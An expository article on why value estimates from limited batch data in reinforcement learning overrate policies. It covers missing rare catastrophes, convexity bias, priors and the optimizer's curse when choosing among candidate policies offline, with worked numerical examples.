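# Why value estimates from limited batch data overrate policies, and how this misleads offline policy selection

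## Estimating a policy's value from a fixed set of observations

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy, or decision rule, would perform, using data collected under a different policy. Engineers, clinicians and marketing departments use it when a direct trial would cost too much or put people at risk. Offline policy selection uses only the recorded data to compare several policies and choose one to deploy. When data are limited, the estimates used in both can be badly wrong, often by rating a policy too highly.

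In a gas turbine, for example, fuel enters through several burners, and the operator can adjust how the flow splits at each one. Good settings deliver the required power while limiting polluting emissions and vibration. Operators traditionally choose settings from tables and experience. Hans (2014), in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*, studied controllers that learn them from a plant's own records. A new controller might perform poorly, or even damage the plant, while being tested on it. Simulation helps only when a sufficiently accurate model of the turbine is available. The same difficulty arises in medicine. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied rules for treating sepsis and note that trying several untested rules on real patients to find the best one may be costly or dangerous.

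### States, actions and values

The usual description of such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has these parts:

- **States**, which describe the situation at one time step. For a turbine: air temperature and pressure, current power output, emissions.
- **Actions**, which are the choices open to the controller, such as the fuel fractions.
- **Transition probabilities** P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s.
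- **Rewards** R(s, a), the expected immediate gain or loss from taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Raw turbine readings from a single moment usually violate this assumption, so Hans describes a separate component that builds a suitable state from several past readings.

A policy π specifies which action to take in each state. Following it produces a series of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Hans generally uses values such as 0.95 or 0.975. At 0.95, a reward twenty steps away still counts for about 36% of an immediate one.

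The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the controller follows π throughout. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the controller takes action a first and follows π afterwards. For a fixed policy the two satisfy the Bellman equations, which split the future into one step and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over all next states s′

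V(s) = Q(s, π(s))

There is one such equation for V in every state, and together they form a linear system. Stack the values in a vector V and the rewards under π in a vector R, and put the transition probabilities under π in a matrix P. The system then reads V = R + γPV, and its solution is

V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. For larger problems one can start from any guess and apply the Bellman equation over and over. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that this repetition converges to the true values of the policy, because the Bellman equation acts as a contraction: with γ below 1, each application shrinks the largest error in the guess by at least the factor γ. To get a single number for a policy, one averages V over the states in which a run may start.

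### From a batch to an estimated model

All of this assumes that P and R are known, but in practice they rarely are. The available data is a batch, a fixed set of recorded transitions that each consist of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An earlier policy, possibly unknown, produced the batch, and nobody can add to it.

The simplest way to use a batch is to count. Let n(s, a) be the number of times the record contains action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) the number of those times that led to s′. Then

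P̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

R̂(s, a) = the average of the rewards recorded for action a in state s

The hats mark estimates. These numbers make up an estimated model, and putting them into the formula above gives an estimated value, V̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹R̂. Where n(s, a) is zero, the fraction is undefined and the analyst has to use an assumption instead. The batch's coverage of a candidate policy is how well it contains the states and actions that the policy would visit and take. With continuous states, counting no longer works, and a regression model such as a neural network replaces the table.

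Two states are enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Take a machine that is either running or stopped. The policy under assessment runs it at full load and, when it stops, attempts a repair. The batch holds ten records of full load, each with a reward of 1; after nine of them the machine was still running, and after one it had stopped. It also holds four repair attempts with a reward of 0, of which two succeeded. With γ = 0.9 the equations are

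V̂(running) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V̂(running) + 0.1 V̂(stopped)]

V̂(stopped) = 0 + 0.9 × [0.5 V̂(running) + 0.5 V̂(stopped)]

The second equation gives V̂(stopped) = 0.818 × V̂(running). Putting that into the first gives V̂(running) = 8.59, and so V̂(stopped) = 7.03.

Suppose that the true chance of a stoppage is 0.2 per step and that the other numbers are right. The true value of the running state is then 7.53, so the estimate is too high by 1.06. Chance can produce this error even when the arithmetic is correct. Ten steps with a stoppage chance of 0.2 produce at most one stoppage about 38% of the time. A record with no stoppages is also quite possible, and it would have put the value at 10.

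### Learning, evaluating and selecting

Three tasks use these methods and are easy to confuse because they may share the same batch and equations.

Learning a policy means searching for the rule with the highest value. The search replaces the fixed action π(s) in the Bellman equation with whichever action currently has the highest Q-value, so errors in the estimated model affect which policy it finds. Evaluating a policy means estimating the value of a given rule, and selecting a policy means choosing the best of several finished candidates. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish evaluation from selection in this way in *Active Offline Policy Selection*. They note that the straightforward way to select a policy is to evaluate every candidate and take the one with the highest estimate.

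Tang and Wiens split the recorded data into two parts, learn a set of candidate policies from the first part under different settings of the learning algorithm, estimate each candidate's value on the second part, and choose the candidate with the highest estimate. People usually choose among prediction models in a similar way, but they can check each prediction against the recorded answer. A candidate policy may choose a different action from the recorded one, and the rewards that followed the recorded action are then little evidence of what the candidate would have earned.

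*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a current use of this procedure. It uses historical data held out from training to rank candidate policies by fitted Q evaluation, which learns a policy's Q-function by repeated regression. Only the highest-ranked few go on to a live test. It is reasonable to be cautious about relying on the estimates alone, since Konyushkova and colleagues judged in 2021 that they were not yet precise enough for choosing which agent to deploy. Choosing the highest estimate also tends to favour candidates whose values happen to be overestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse or winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) attributes an optimistic bias in model-based evaluation to this effect.

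### Two sources of spread

*Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a policy's value, internal variance and parametric variance.

Internal variance comes from chance within a single run. Even someone who knew every probability of the machine above could not predict when it would stop. Under the true model, returns from separate runs starting in the running state have a mean of 7.53 and a standard deviation of about 1.20. More records do not reduce this spread, but it can still matter when choosing a policy. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) allows for rankings based on the whole distribution of returns, since people doing safety-critical work may care about the variance as well as the mean.

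Parametric variance, or parametric uncertainty, arises because the model is estimated from finite data. Suppose many analysts each estimate the same value from a separate batch with ten records of the running state. If they all know the true repair probability and the rewards, and have to estimate only the stoppage rate, their value estimates will have a standard deviation of about 1.19. With a hundred records each, the standard deviation falls to 0.37, and with a thousand it falls to 0.12. The standard deviation across single runs stays at 1.20 however many records the analysts have.

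The analysts' estimates are also slightly too high on average. With ten records each, the mean estimate is 7.72 against a true value of 7.53, even though their estimates of the stoppage rate average exactly 0.2. This happens because the value is a curved function of the rate. Estimating the rate at 0.1 raises the estimated value by 1.06, whereas estimating it at 0.3 lowers it by only 0.83, so the errors do not cancel. Mannor and colleagues show that this kind of bias is general, because the estimate contains the inverse of an estimated matrix, and the average of an inverse differs from the inverse of the average. The bias can go in either direction, depending on the problem. They also found it small compared with the spread of the estimates, as it is here (0.18 against 1.19), and concluded that correcting for it is not useful. Their result holds for a policy fixed in advance, and they left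 open the further bias that may arise from maximising over policies.

The same paper measured parametric spread in the records of a mail-order firm that had to decide whether to send each customer a catalogue. The records covered about 1.72 million customers and more than 160 million transactions. The paper sorted customers into 64 states according to how recently they had bought, how often, and how much they had spent. Chance variation in individual cases averages out over so many customers, so parametric spread is what matters to the firm. To measure it, the paper divided the data into segments and estimated the value of the firm's existing mailing policy from each one. With 0.66 million transactions per segment, the standard deviation of the estimates was 6.4% of the value; with 16.26 million, it was still 2.9%.

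The spread fell by a factor of just over two over this range. With independent samples from a true Markov process, it would have fallen by a factor of about five, roughly in line with the square root of the amount of data. The slower decline may be partly because the 64 states are a crude summary of real customers. Mannor and colleagues attribute the looser fit of their variance formula on these data to the lack of a "real" Markov process. So for many real records, the spread probably falls more slowly than the square-root rule implies.

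### A wrong number and a wrong ranking

An estimate can miss the true value by a wide margin and still lead to the right choice. Write the estimate for policy i as its true value plus an error, v̂ᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ. The comparison between two policies is then

v̂ᵢ − v̂ⱼ = (vᵢ − vⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ)

Equal errors, however large, don't change how the two policies rank. If policy i is truly better, policy j gets the higher estimate only when eⱼ exceeds eᵢ by more than the true difference in their values.

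Researchers therefore use separate measures for the two kinds of failure. Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the true value. Regret is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the one selected. Rank correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. It is 1 when the estimated order is exactly right and −1 when the order is reversed. *HOPE* (2023) uses it to compare estimators for e-learning and healthcare. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports regret at k, the regret that remains if one can pick the best of the k highest-ranked candidates, which suits cases where a few live trials are possible.

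Three invented policies show how far the measures can diverge:

| | True value | Estimates, all 1 too high | Estimates, only C wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Policy B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Policy C | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Regret | | 0 | 1.5 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −0.5 |

The estimates in the last column are closer to the truth on average, and they lead to the worst policy of the three.

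The absolute size of a value estimate still matters for some decisions. Hans describes an autonomous system that deploys a new policy only if its estimated value reaches a set minimum, and an error common to all candidates could raise every estimate above that minimum. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise notes that relative values are enough for selecting a policy, but judging the cost and danger of deploying one may require an absolute value.

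Equal errors would not change which policy is selected, but there is a clear reason to doubt that the errors will be equal. Policies that visit the same states and take the same actions rely on the same estimated probabilities, so they share much of the same error. Where the policies differ, one may rely on probabilities estimated from hundreds of records and another on probabilities estimated from three or four.

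In a small example from Hans, a controller in state 1 can stay put for a guaranteed reward of 0.1 per step, or move at no cost to state 2 or 3, each with probability one half. In those two states it can gamble repeatedly, winning 2 or losing 2.1 with equal chances, for an average loss of 0.05 per step. His batch has thirteen observations. The three records of staying put all show 0.1. The two gambles in state 2 produced one win and one loss, and the four in state 3 produced three wins and one loss.

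With γ = 0.95, plain counting estimates the value of staying in state 1 at 2.00, which is correct, and the value of leaving to gamble forever at 6.92, when the true value is −0.95. Choosing the higher estimate therefore gives a regret of 2.95, and nearly all of the error comes from four records in one state. If the odds are fair, four gambles produce at least three wins with probability 5/16.

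## How rare catastrophes go missing from the estimates

Small counts are especially misleading when the outcome that matters is rare, because a small sample often won't contain it. Suppose an action in some state leads with probability p to a catastrophic state, one that brings a large loss or ends the flow of reward. If the batch holds n independent records of that action in that state, the chance that none of them contains the catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ.

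| Chance per visit | 10 visits | 20 visits | 50 visits | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| p = 0.05 | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| p = 0.1 | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

Here n counts only the records of that state and action, so it can be tiny even in a large batch. If one transition in a thousand involves the dangerous action, a batch of 10,000 transitions has about ten records of it.

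### Right on average, wrong in every batch

With plain counting, an analyst who finds no catastrophe in the records estimates its probability as zero. Counting is still unbiased, because the estimates average to the true probability p over many batches. But an analyst has only one batch, and it probably contains no catastrophe if p = 0.05 and the batch has ten visits. In that case, about 60% of batches give an estimate of 0, 32% give 0.1, and 9% give 0.2 or more. None gives 0.05, because the possible estimates go up in steps of 0.1. The batches that do contain a catastrophe give an average estimate of about 0.125, two and a half times the true probability, which offsets the zeros from the other batches.

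A clean record does limit how large p can plausibly be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one record in twenty would be clean. After fifty clean visits, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is therefore about 6%. For ten visits, the approximation gives 30%, and the exact bound is 26%.

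In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (2007), Mannor, Simester and colleagues treat any transition missing from the data as impossible. They acknowledge that this adds some bias when the transition can happen, but they do not account for that bias. Their finding that bias is usually small compared with the spread of the estimates therefore can't be assumed to hold for rare catastrophes.

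### Overestimating a single fixed policy

One policy is enough for the check, with no alternatives to choose from. The policy earns 1 per step until a catastrophe, which has probability p at each step, ends the flow of reward for good. Its value satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, so

V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.1, the true value is 1/0.145 = 6.90. Now suppose that an analyst has ten records of the policy's action and estimates p as k/10, where k is the number of catastrophes among them. Each possible k leads to one value estimate:

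| Catastrophes in 10 records | Probability | Estimated value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3487 | 20.00 | 6.974 |
| 1 | 0.3874 | 6.90 | 2.672 |
| 2 | 0.1937 | 4.17 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.0574 | 2.99 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 0.0112 | 2.33 | 0.026 |
| 5 or more | 0.0016 | 1.90 or less | 0.003 |
| Mean estimate | | | 10.65 |

The mean estimate is 3.76 too high, or 54% above the true value, even though the estimates of p average exactly 0.1. The clean batches alone contribute 6.97 to the mean, which is more than the true value.

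As with the machine's stoppage rate, the errors do not cancel, because V is a convex function of p. Missing the catastrophe raises the estimate by 13.10, while counting it twice lowers the estimate by only 2.73. By Jensen's inequality, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out in an appendix, the average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average input. For a concave function the inequality is reversed, and for a straight line the two values are equal.

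In this example the median estimate equals the true value, 6.90. About 35% of batches give too high an estimate and 26% too low. The bias comes more from the size of the overestimates than from their number.

More records help, though not at once. With twenty records the mean estimate falls to 8.67, and with fifty to 7.50. With ten records, the error also depends on how rare the catastrophe is:

| Chance per step | True value | Mean estimate | Overestimation |
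|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.81 | 18.74 | 1.93 |
| 0.05 | 10.26 | 14.49 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 6.90 | 10.65 | 3.76 |
| 0.2 | 4.17 | 6.12 | 1.96 |

A one-in-a-hundred catastrophe is missing from 90% of such batches, but its absence inflates the estimate less, because it usually comes late and discounting gives little weight to the years after it. The bias is largest at intermediate rates, where the catastrophe is common enough to lower the true value substantially but rare enough to be absent from many batches.

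The discount factor matters even more. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, ten records give a mean estimate of 1.83 against a true value of 1.82. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the true value to 9.17 and the mean estimate to 39.6, because a batch with no catastrophes gives an estimate of 100. Mannor and colleagues note that errors in the transition probabilities can cause large errors in value when γ is close to 1, and the bias in their mail-order data also rose with γ.

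### Why a formula for the bias does not repair it

Mannor and colleagues derive a formula for the bias that could be used to correct the estimate, but it keeps only the leading terms of a series expansion. For the policy above, the formula reduces to γ²V³p(1 − p)/n, which equals 2.66 at the true p, or about 70% of the actual bias.

The shortfall is not surprising. Mannor and colleagues (2004) justified dropping the later terms when the errors in the transition probabilities are smaller than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.053 at γ = 0.95. With ten records and a true rate of 0.1, the estimated rate is either exactly right or wrong by at least 0.1, which exceeds that limit.

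A worse difficulty in practice is that nobody knows the true p, so the analyst has to use the estimated one. In a batch with no catastrophes, the estimated p is zero, which makes the factor p(1 − p) zero, and with it the calculated bias and variance. The value estimate of 20, the most inflated one possible, therefore gets no correction and appears to have no uncertainty. In a batch with one catastrophe, the value estimate happens to be right, but the bias formula would subtract 2.66 and make it wrong.

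Hans notes a similar problem with the usual frequency-based measure of uncertainty, which is zero when the only two observations are identical.

### Losses that leave the average correct

Not every rare loss produces this bias. Suppose a policy makes a single risky move that earns 10 and loses 50 with probability p, and nothing after that move depends on p. The policy's value is 10 − 50p, which is linear in p, so the mean estimate equals the true value. At p = 0.1, both are 5. Individual estimates are still poor, because 35% of batches of ten contain no loss and give an estimate of 10.

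A loss that can recur indefinitely doesn't create the bias either, provided the policy carries on afterwards as before. If each step brings a reward of 1 and, with probability p, a loss of L, the value is (1 − Lp)/(1 − γ), which is again linear in p however large L is. Mannor and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of the model. The value is nonlinear in the transition probabilities but linear in the rewards, so errors in the rewards alone cause spread without bias.

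The nonlinearity comes from using the same uncertain number more than once. Suppose a route crosses two separate ledges, each with a 0.1 chance of a fall, and the batch has ten independent records for each. The estimated chance of surviving both averages 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct because the two errors are independent. If the route instead crosses one ledge twice, the analyst squares a single estimate, and the average becomes 0.819. With twenty crossings of the same ledge, the true chance of survival is 12%, but the estimates average 40%. Under these assumptions, a policy's value estimate is unbiased if the policy never returns to a state, but repeated exposure to the same hazard biases it.

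A catastrophe can both cause a loss and end the reward flow, and the two effects then compound. Suppose the catastrophe in the running example also brings a loss of 20. The true value becomes (1 − 20 × 0.1)/0.145 = −6.90, so the policy is worse than doing nothing, but the estimate from ten records averages +0.81. The errors in the estimated loss and the estimated rate come from the same missing events, and Mannor and colleagues warn that such correlation lets errors in the rewards contribute to the bias too.

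### What a prior does to unseen transitions

Bayesian estimation avoids probabilities of exactly zero by adding imaginary records to the real ones. For transition probabilities the usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which assigns a number αⱼ to each possible next state j. After Nⱼ observed transitions to state j out of N in total, the average of the updated distribution (the posterior mean) is

P̂(j) = (αⱼ + Nⱼ) / (α₀ + N)

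where α₀ is the sum of all the αⱼ. The αⱼ work like counts that the analyst had before looking at the data. An unseen transition gets the probability αⱼ/(α₀ + N), which shrinks as the real records accumulate.

How much difference this makes depends on α. Hans discusses three settings, and a problem with 100 states shows how they differ. Suppose an action was recorded ten times and led to the same ordinary state each time, and one of the other 99 states is catastrophic.

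- **α = 0** reproduces plain counting. The catastrophe gets probability zero.
- **α = 1 for every state** amounts to 100 imaginary records against ten real ones. The state that actually followed all ten times gets a probability of only 0.10, and the other 99 share the remaining 0.90.
- **α = m/|S|**, which Hans prefers, divides m imaginary records among all |S| states, where m is the average number of next states that one expects an action to have. With m = 2, the observed state gets 0.835 and the catastrophic one gets 0.0017.

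Hans regards the first two settings as unreasonable extremes for most applications. His compromise keeps the model close to the data but leaves some uncertainty even when all the observations are identical. If the true chance of catastrophe is 0.1, however, an estimate of 0.0017 is still about sixty times too low. An even prior contains no information about which unseen state is dangerous, and it gives the same small probability to unseen states that happen to be very good.

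An analyst who knows where a catastrophe could occur can use a model with just two outcomes, catastrophe and survival, and add one imaginary record of each as a prior. A batch of ten records with no catastrophes then gives an estimated catastrophe rate of 1/12, and the estimated value of the running example falls from 20 to 7.74, much closer to the true 6.90. But the average estimate over all batches is 5.42, which is too low. If the true catastrophe rate is 0.01, the same prior gives a mean estimate of 7.45 for a policy worth 16.81, a larger error than plain counting gives.

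So with ten records, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. A prior can usefully add outside knowledge, such as failure rates from similar machines, but without such knowledge, using a prior only replaces one assumption about unseen events with another.

Because the formula is convex in the rate, the estimate also depends on what is averaged. After a clean batch of ten, putting the average rate of 1/12 into the formula gives 7.74, while averaging the value over the whole posterior distribution gives 9.96. Under this prior, 9.96 is the correct expected value, and an analyst who wants a cautious figure should know which of the two a program reports.

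### How the data were gathered

Which states have too few records depends on who or what produced the batch. A careful plant operator avoids dangerous settings, so the batch contains few records of them. The value estimate for a riskier controller then depends on the few times the operator came close to those settings.

Collecting the batch with random actions does not solve this. In one of Hans's test problems, a canoeist on a river earns more the closer he gets to a waterfall, but has to start again from the top if he goes over. A canoeist who paddles at random spends most of his time near the start, away from the waterfall. In the one-dimensional version, turbulence moves the canoe by a random amount between −2.5 and 2.5 units at each step, so a canoeist who tries to hold position one unit from the edge goes over with probability 0.3. If the batch contains three such steps, there is a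 34% chance that none of them ended in a fall. Similarly, a batch from Hans's maze with a trap may contain no accidental step into the trap from the square beside it.

The estimates also depend on the rule for when to stop recording. The calculations so far assume that n is fixed in advance. If the record instead always runs until the first catastrophe and then stops, every batch contains exactly one catastrophe, and the estimated rate after N steps is 1/N. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the mean value estimate is then 5.84, below the true 6.90. Overestimation from missing catastrophes therefore arises in records that end for some other reason, such as the close of a reporting period or the operator's decision to switch to something safer. Such records are probably more common for a plant that is still running.

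### Estimating rare events in simulators and from short records

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied rare events directly, but mostly with resources that offline selection lacks. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) considers events that happen independently of the action taken, such as a failed network link or a gust of wind that overturns a robot. To meet the paper's definition, an event must have both a low probability and a large effect on the value function.

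Their remedy uses a simulator in which the rate of the rare event can be raised. If the true rate is ε and the simulator uses a higher rate ε̂, the algorithm corrects for the difference by importance sampling. It multiplies what it learns from each rare event by ε/ε̂, and what it learns from each ordinary transition by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). If the true rate is 0.001 and the simulated rate is 0.5, the weights are 0.002 and 1.998, so rare events occur in half of all steps without dominating the estimate. The algorithm adjusts ε̂ as it runs, according to how much the rare events contribute to the value.

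In a test on small random problems with ε = 0.001, Frank and colleagues compared this method with ordinary temporal-difference learning, which updates a value estimate after each transition. They allowed the ordinary method 2,300 transitions for every one that the new method used, about the number needed for a 90% chance of seeing at least one rare event. The new method was still more accurate. They also applied it to a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm's simulated failure rate converged to about one per link every 54 days, and its estimate quickly stabilized. The ordinary method reached the same value only after a long period of large fluctuations. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same kind of reweighting to learn policies for edge computing, where the rare events are failures.

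These results show how much effort plain sampling can waste, but the method needs a suitable simulator and the true value of ε. An analyst with a fixed batch often has neither, and can't determine ε from a batch that contains no catastrophes. Frank and colleagues say that ε could be learned from data, but they expect this to be difficult in practice.

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) gives a more encouraging result for limited data. It examines whether a rare event can be predicted from records much shorter than the typical wait for it. The paper compares two ways to estimate a value in Markov chains with finitely many states. The Monte Carlo method averages the outcomes of whole runs, while least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) combines information from single transitions. LSTD can reach a given relative accuracy, with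 error measured as a fraction of the tiny quantity being estimated, using far less data.

For example, suppose a disaster requires four slips in a row, each from a different state and each with probability 0.1. The full sequence has probability 0.0001, so there is a 90% chance that a thousand complete runs won't include it. But a batch with a hundred records from each of the four states almost certainly contains all four slips, and multiplying their estimated frequencies gives a usable estimate of the probability of a disaster that was never recorded. The estimated models described earlier combine transitions in the same way.

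If any one of the slips is missing from the batch, the product of their estimated probabilities is zero and the advantage disappears. With ten records per state, this happens 82% of the time. When a catastrophe happens in one step from an ordinary state, there are no separate slips to combine, so its estimated probability depends entirely on whether the batch contains it.

### Rare gains

An unseen rare gain, by contrast, makes a policy look worse than it is. For example, a policy might earn nothing while it searches and have a 0.1 chance at each step of finding a source that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.95, such a source is worth 20, so the value of searching satisfies V = 0.95 × [0.1 × 20 + 0.9V], which gives 13.10. Because this value is concave in the chance of success, estimates from ten records average only 9.35. That is too low by 3.76, the same amount by which the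 estimate in the catastrophe example was too high, and the estimate is zero in 35% of batches.

Rare events can also hinder learning. Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, studied an agent that looks for a partner to cooperate with when most candidates are not interested, and that can receive at most one positive reward per episode. Gradient-based methods had trouble finding a good policy because most of the experience gave them no gradient to follow. The rarity of successes did not affect an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their results.

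A gain that appears in a small sample is exaggerated, just as a catastrophe is. In another of Hans's test problems, an archer moves the aim around a target before shooting, with a 0.5 chance of a hit from the centre and 0.06 from a corner. The practice episodes start in the centre and last 25 steps, so the edges get few shots. Two shots from a corner include at least one hit about 12% of the time, and the corner's estimated chance of a hit is then at least 0.5, the true chance from the centre.

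The two kinds of missing event lead an analyst to opposite mistakes. Suppose the alternative is a safe policy known to be worth 10. In 35% of batches, the analyst wrongly adopts the policy with the hidden catastrophe because its estimate is 20. The analyst wrongly rejects the searching policy just as often, because its estimate is zero. The regret is 3.10 in both cases, but only the first mistake puts a dangerous policy into operation.

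## How picking the highest estimate produces overestimation

A catastrophe missing from the data can inflate the estimate of a single policy's value. Picking the policy with the highest estimate adds another error, called the optimizer's curse, even if every estimate is right on average.

### Why the highest estimate is too high on average

Let v̂₁, …, v̂ₙ be the estimates for n policies. In any batch, the largest estimate is at least as large as any particular one:

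max(v̂₁, …, v̂ₙ) ≥ v̂ⱼ for every j

Averaging both sides over all possible batches preserves the inequality, so E[max v̂ᵢ] ≥ E[v̂ⱼ] for every j. That includes the policy with the highest average estimate, and therefore

E[max v̂ᵢ] ≥ max E[v̂ᵢ]

The two sides are equal only if the same policy has the highest estimate, or ties for it, in every batch. The proof does not require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution.

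If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is the true value of the best policy. The highest estimate therefore exceeds, on average, what even the best policy is worth. The selected policy may be worth less than that. Write s for the selected policy and b for the truly best one:

v̂ₛ − vₛ = (v̂ₛ − v_b) + (v_b − vₛ)

The last bracket is the regret, which is never negative. The bracket before it is at least v̂_b − v_b, because the selected policy has the highest estimate. The difference v̂_b − v_b averages zero. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses the same two comparisons to prove that the selected option's expected overestimation cannot be negative.

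Mannor and colleagues give a minimal example in their 2007 article. An MDP has one state and two actions, both with random rewards that average zero. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the batch has 100 records of each action, the higher of the two sample averages is about 0.056 on average. Repeating the chosen action forever with γ = 0.98 multiplies this error by 50, so the policy's estimated value is about 2.8 on average, although its true value is zero.

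Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of each course of action and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They define an option's true value as the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find, and they assume that each estimate is unbiased given the true values. Even so, a decision maker who always takes the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average.

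### How large the effect is

Suppose that n policies have the same true value and that their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by these amounts on average:

| Number of policies | Expected overestimation | Chance that the highest estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 87.5% |
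| 4 | 1.03σ | 94% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 99.9% |
| 25 | 1.97σ | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | over 99.99% |

The last column equals 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, since the highest estimate is too low only if all n estimates are too low. The expected overestimation grows slowly with n and never exceeds σ√(2 ln n). Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds about one standard deviation, so having many candidates is less of a problem than a large σ.

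These figures assume independent errors. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share inputs, such as the amount of oil in a field when a company compares ways of developing it. Shared errors give no single option an advantage. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the amounts in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the highest of ten estimates therefore has an expected overestimation of 0.77σ instead of 1.54σ. Picking among ten variants of one controller that mostly visit the same states should produce less overestimation than picking among ten unrelated controllers.

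Differences in true value also reduce the overestimation. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their article understated the overestimation because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in a short notice:

| Δ | Overestimation as first published | Corrected overestimation | Chance of picking the best |
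|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With Δ = 1, the overestimation is more than twice the published figure, so the effect persists across a wider range of problems than readers of the original article would expect.

The table also shows why overestimation is a poor guide to regret. Overestimation is largest at Δ = 0, yet regret is zero there because all three options are equally good. At Δ = 1 overestimation is smaller, but the analyst picks a worse option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 whenever that happens.

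Whether to correct the winning estimate depends on how much the options differ. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared correction methods for randomized experiments, partly on simulations matched to data from an online testing platform. Leaving the estimate uncorrected worked best when the treatments differed greatly, while cross-fitting, which uses separate data for choosing and evaluating, worked best when they were similar. The best correction also depended on the decision maker's objective.

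### When each estimate is already biased

Estimates of policies with rare catastrophes are already too high on average, and picking the highest estimate adds to this error. In the earlier example with a 0.1 chance of catastrophe per step, the policy's true value was 6.90, but estimates from ten records averaged 10.65.

Suppose there are five such policies that use different actions, each with its own ten records. The chance that at least one of the five has a clean record is 1 − 0.651⁵, or 88%, and when one does, the highest estimate is 20. Over all batches, the highest estimate averages 18.46, which is 11.56 too high. Each policy's estimate was already 3.76 too high on average, and taking the highest adds the other 7.80.

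*What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) calls these two parts systematic bias and selection bias, and estimates their shares in 5,610 transport infrastructure decisions from 2000 to 2014, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. In total, the selected projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated, and the paper attributes only about 24% of this to systematic bias, such as overoptimism or deliberately low bids. If so, training people to make more realistic estimates would remove only a minor part of the overrun. But nobody observes the true cost of a project that was never built, so the split depends on a statistical model of the missing costs.

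### Why the least certain option wins too often

When the estimates are equally uncertain, the highest one is too high on average, but its policy is still the most likely to be the best. If some estimates are more uncertain than others, a different policy may be the better choice.

Suppose ten policies have the same true value. The estimates for nine of them have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate for the tenth has a standard deviation of 5. By the square-root rule, this could happen if each of the nine estimates depends on 100 records and the tenth on only four. If all ten estimates were equally uncertain, each policy would have the highest estimate 10% of the time. Instead, the tenth policy has the highest estimate about 38% of the time, and when it does, that estimate is about 4.9 too high on average.

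Its estimate is also often the lowest of the ten, but that doesn't affect the choice. An analyst who picks the highest estimate acts on large positive errors and ignores large negative ones.

If the uncertain policy's true value is 1 lower than that of the others, it still has the highest estimate about 31% of the time. If its estimate had a standard deviation of 1, this would happen less than 2% of the time.

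The effect of uncertainty on selection depends on the number of candidates. If two policies are equally good and their estimates have symmetric errors, the one with the less certain estimate ranks higher half the time, however uncertain that estimate is. If that policy is worse, more uncertainty raises its chance of ranking higher towards one half but never beyond. With more candidates, a policy must outrank several others to be selected, and one whose estimate has a large spread is more likely to do so.

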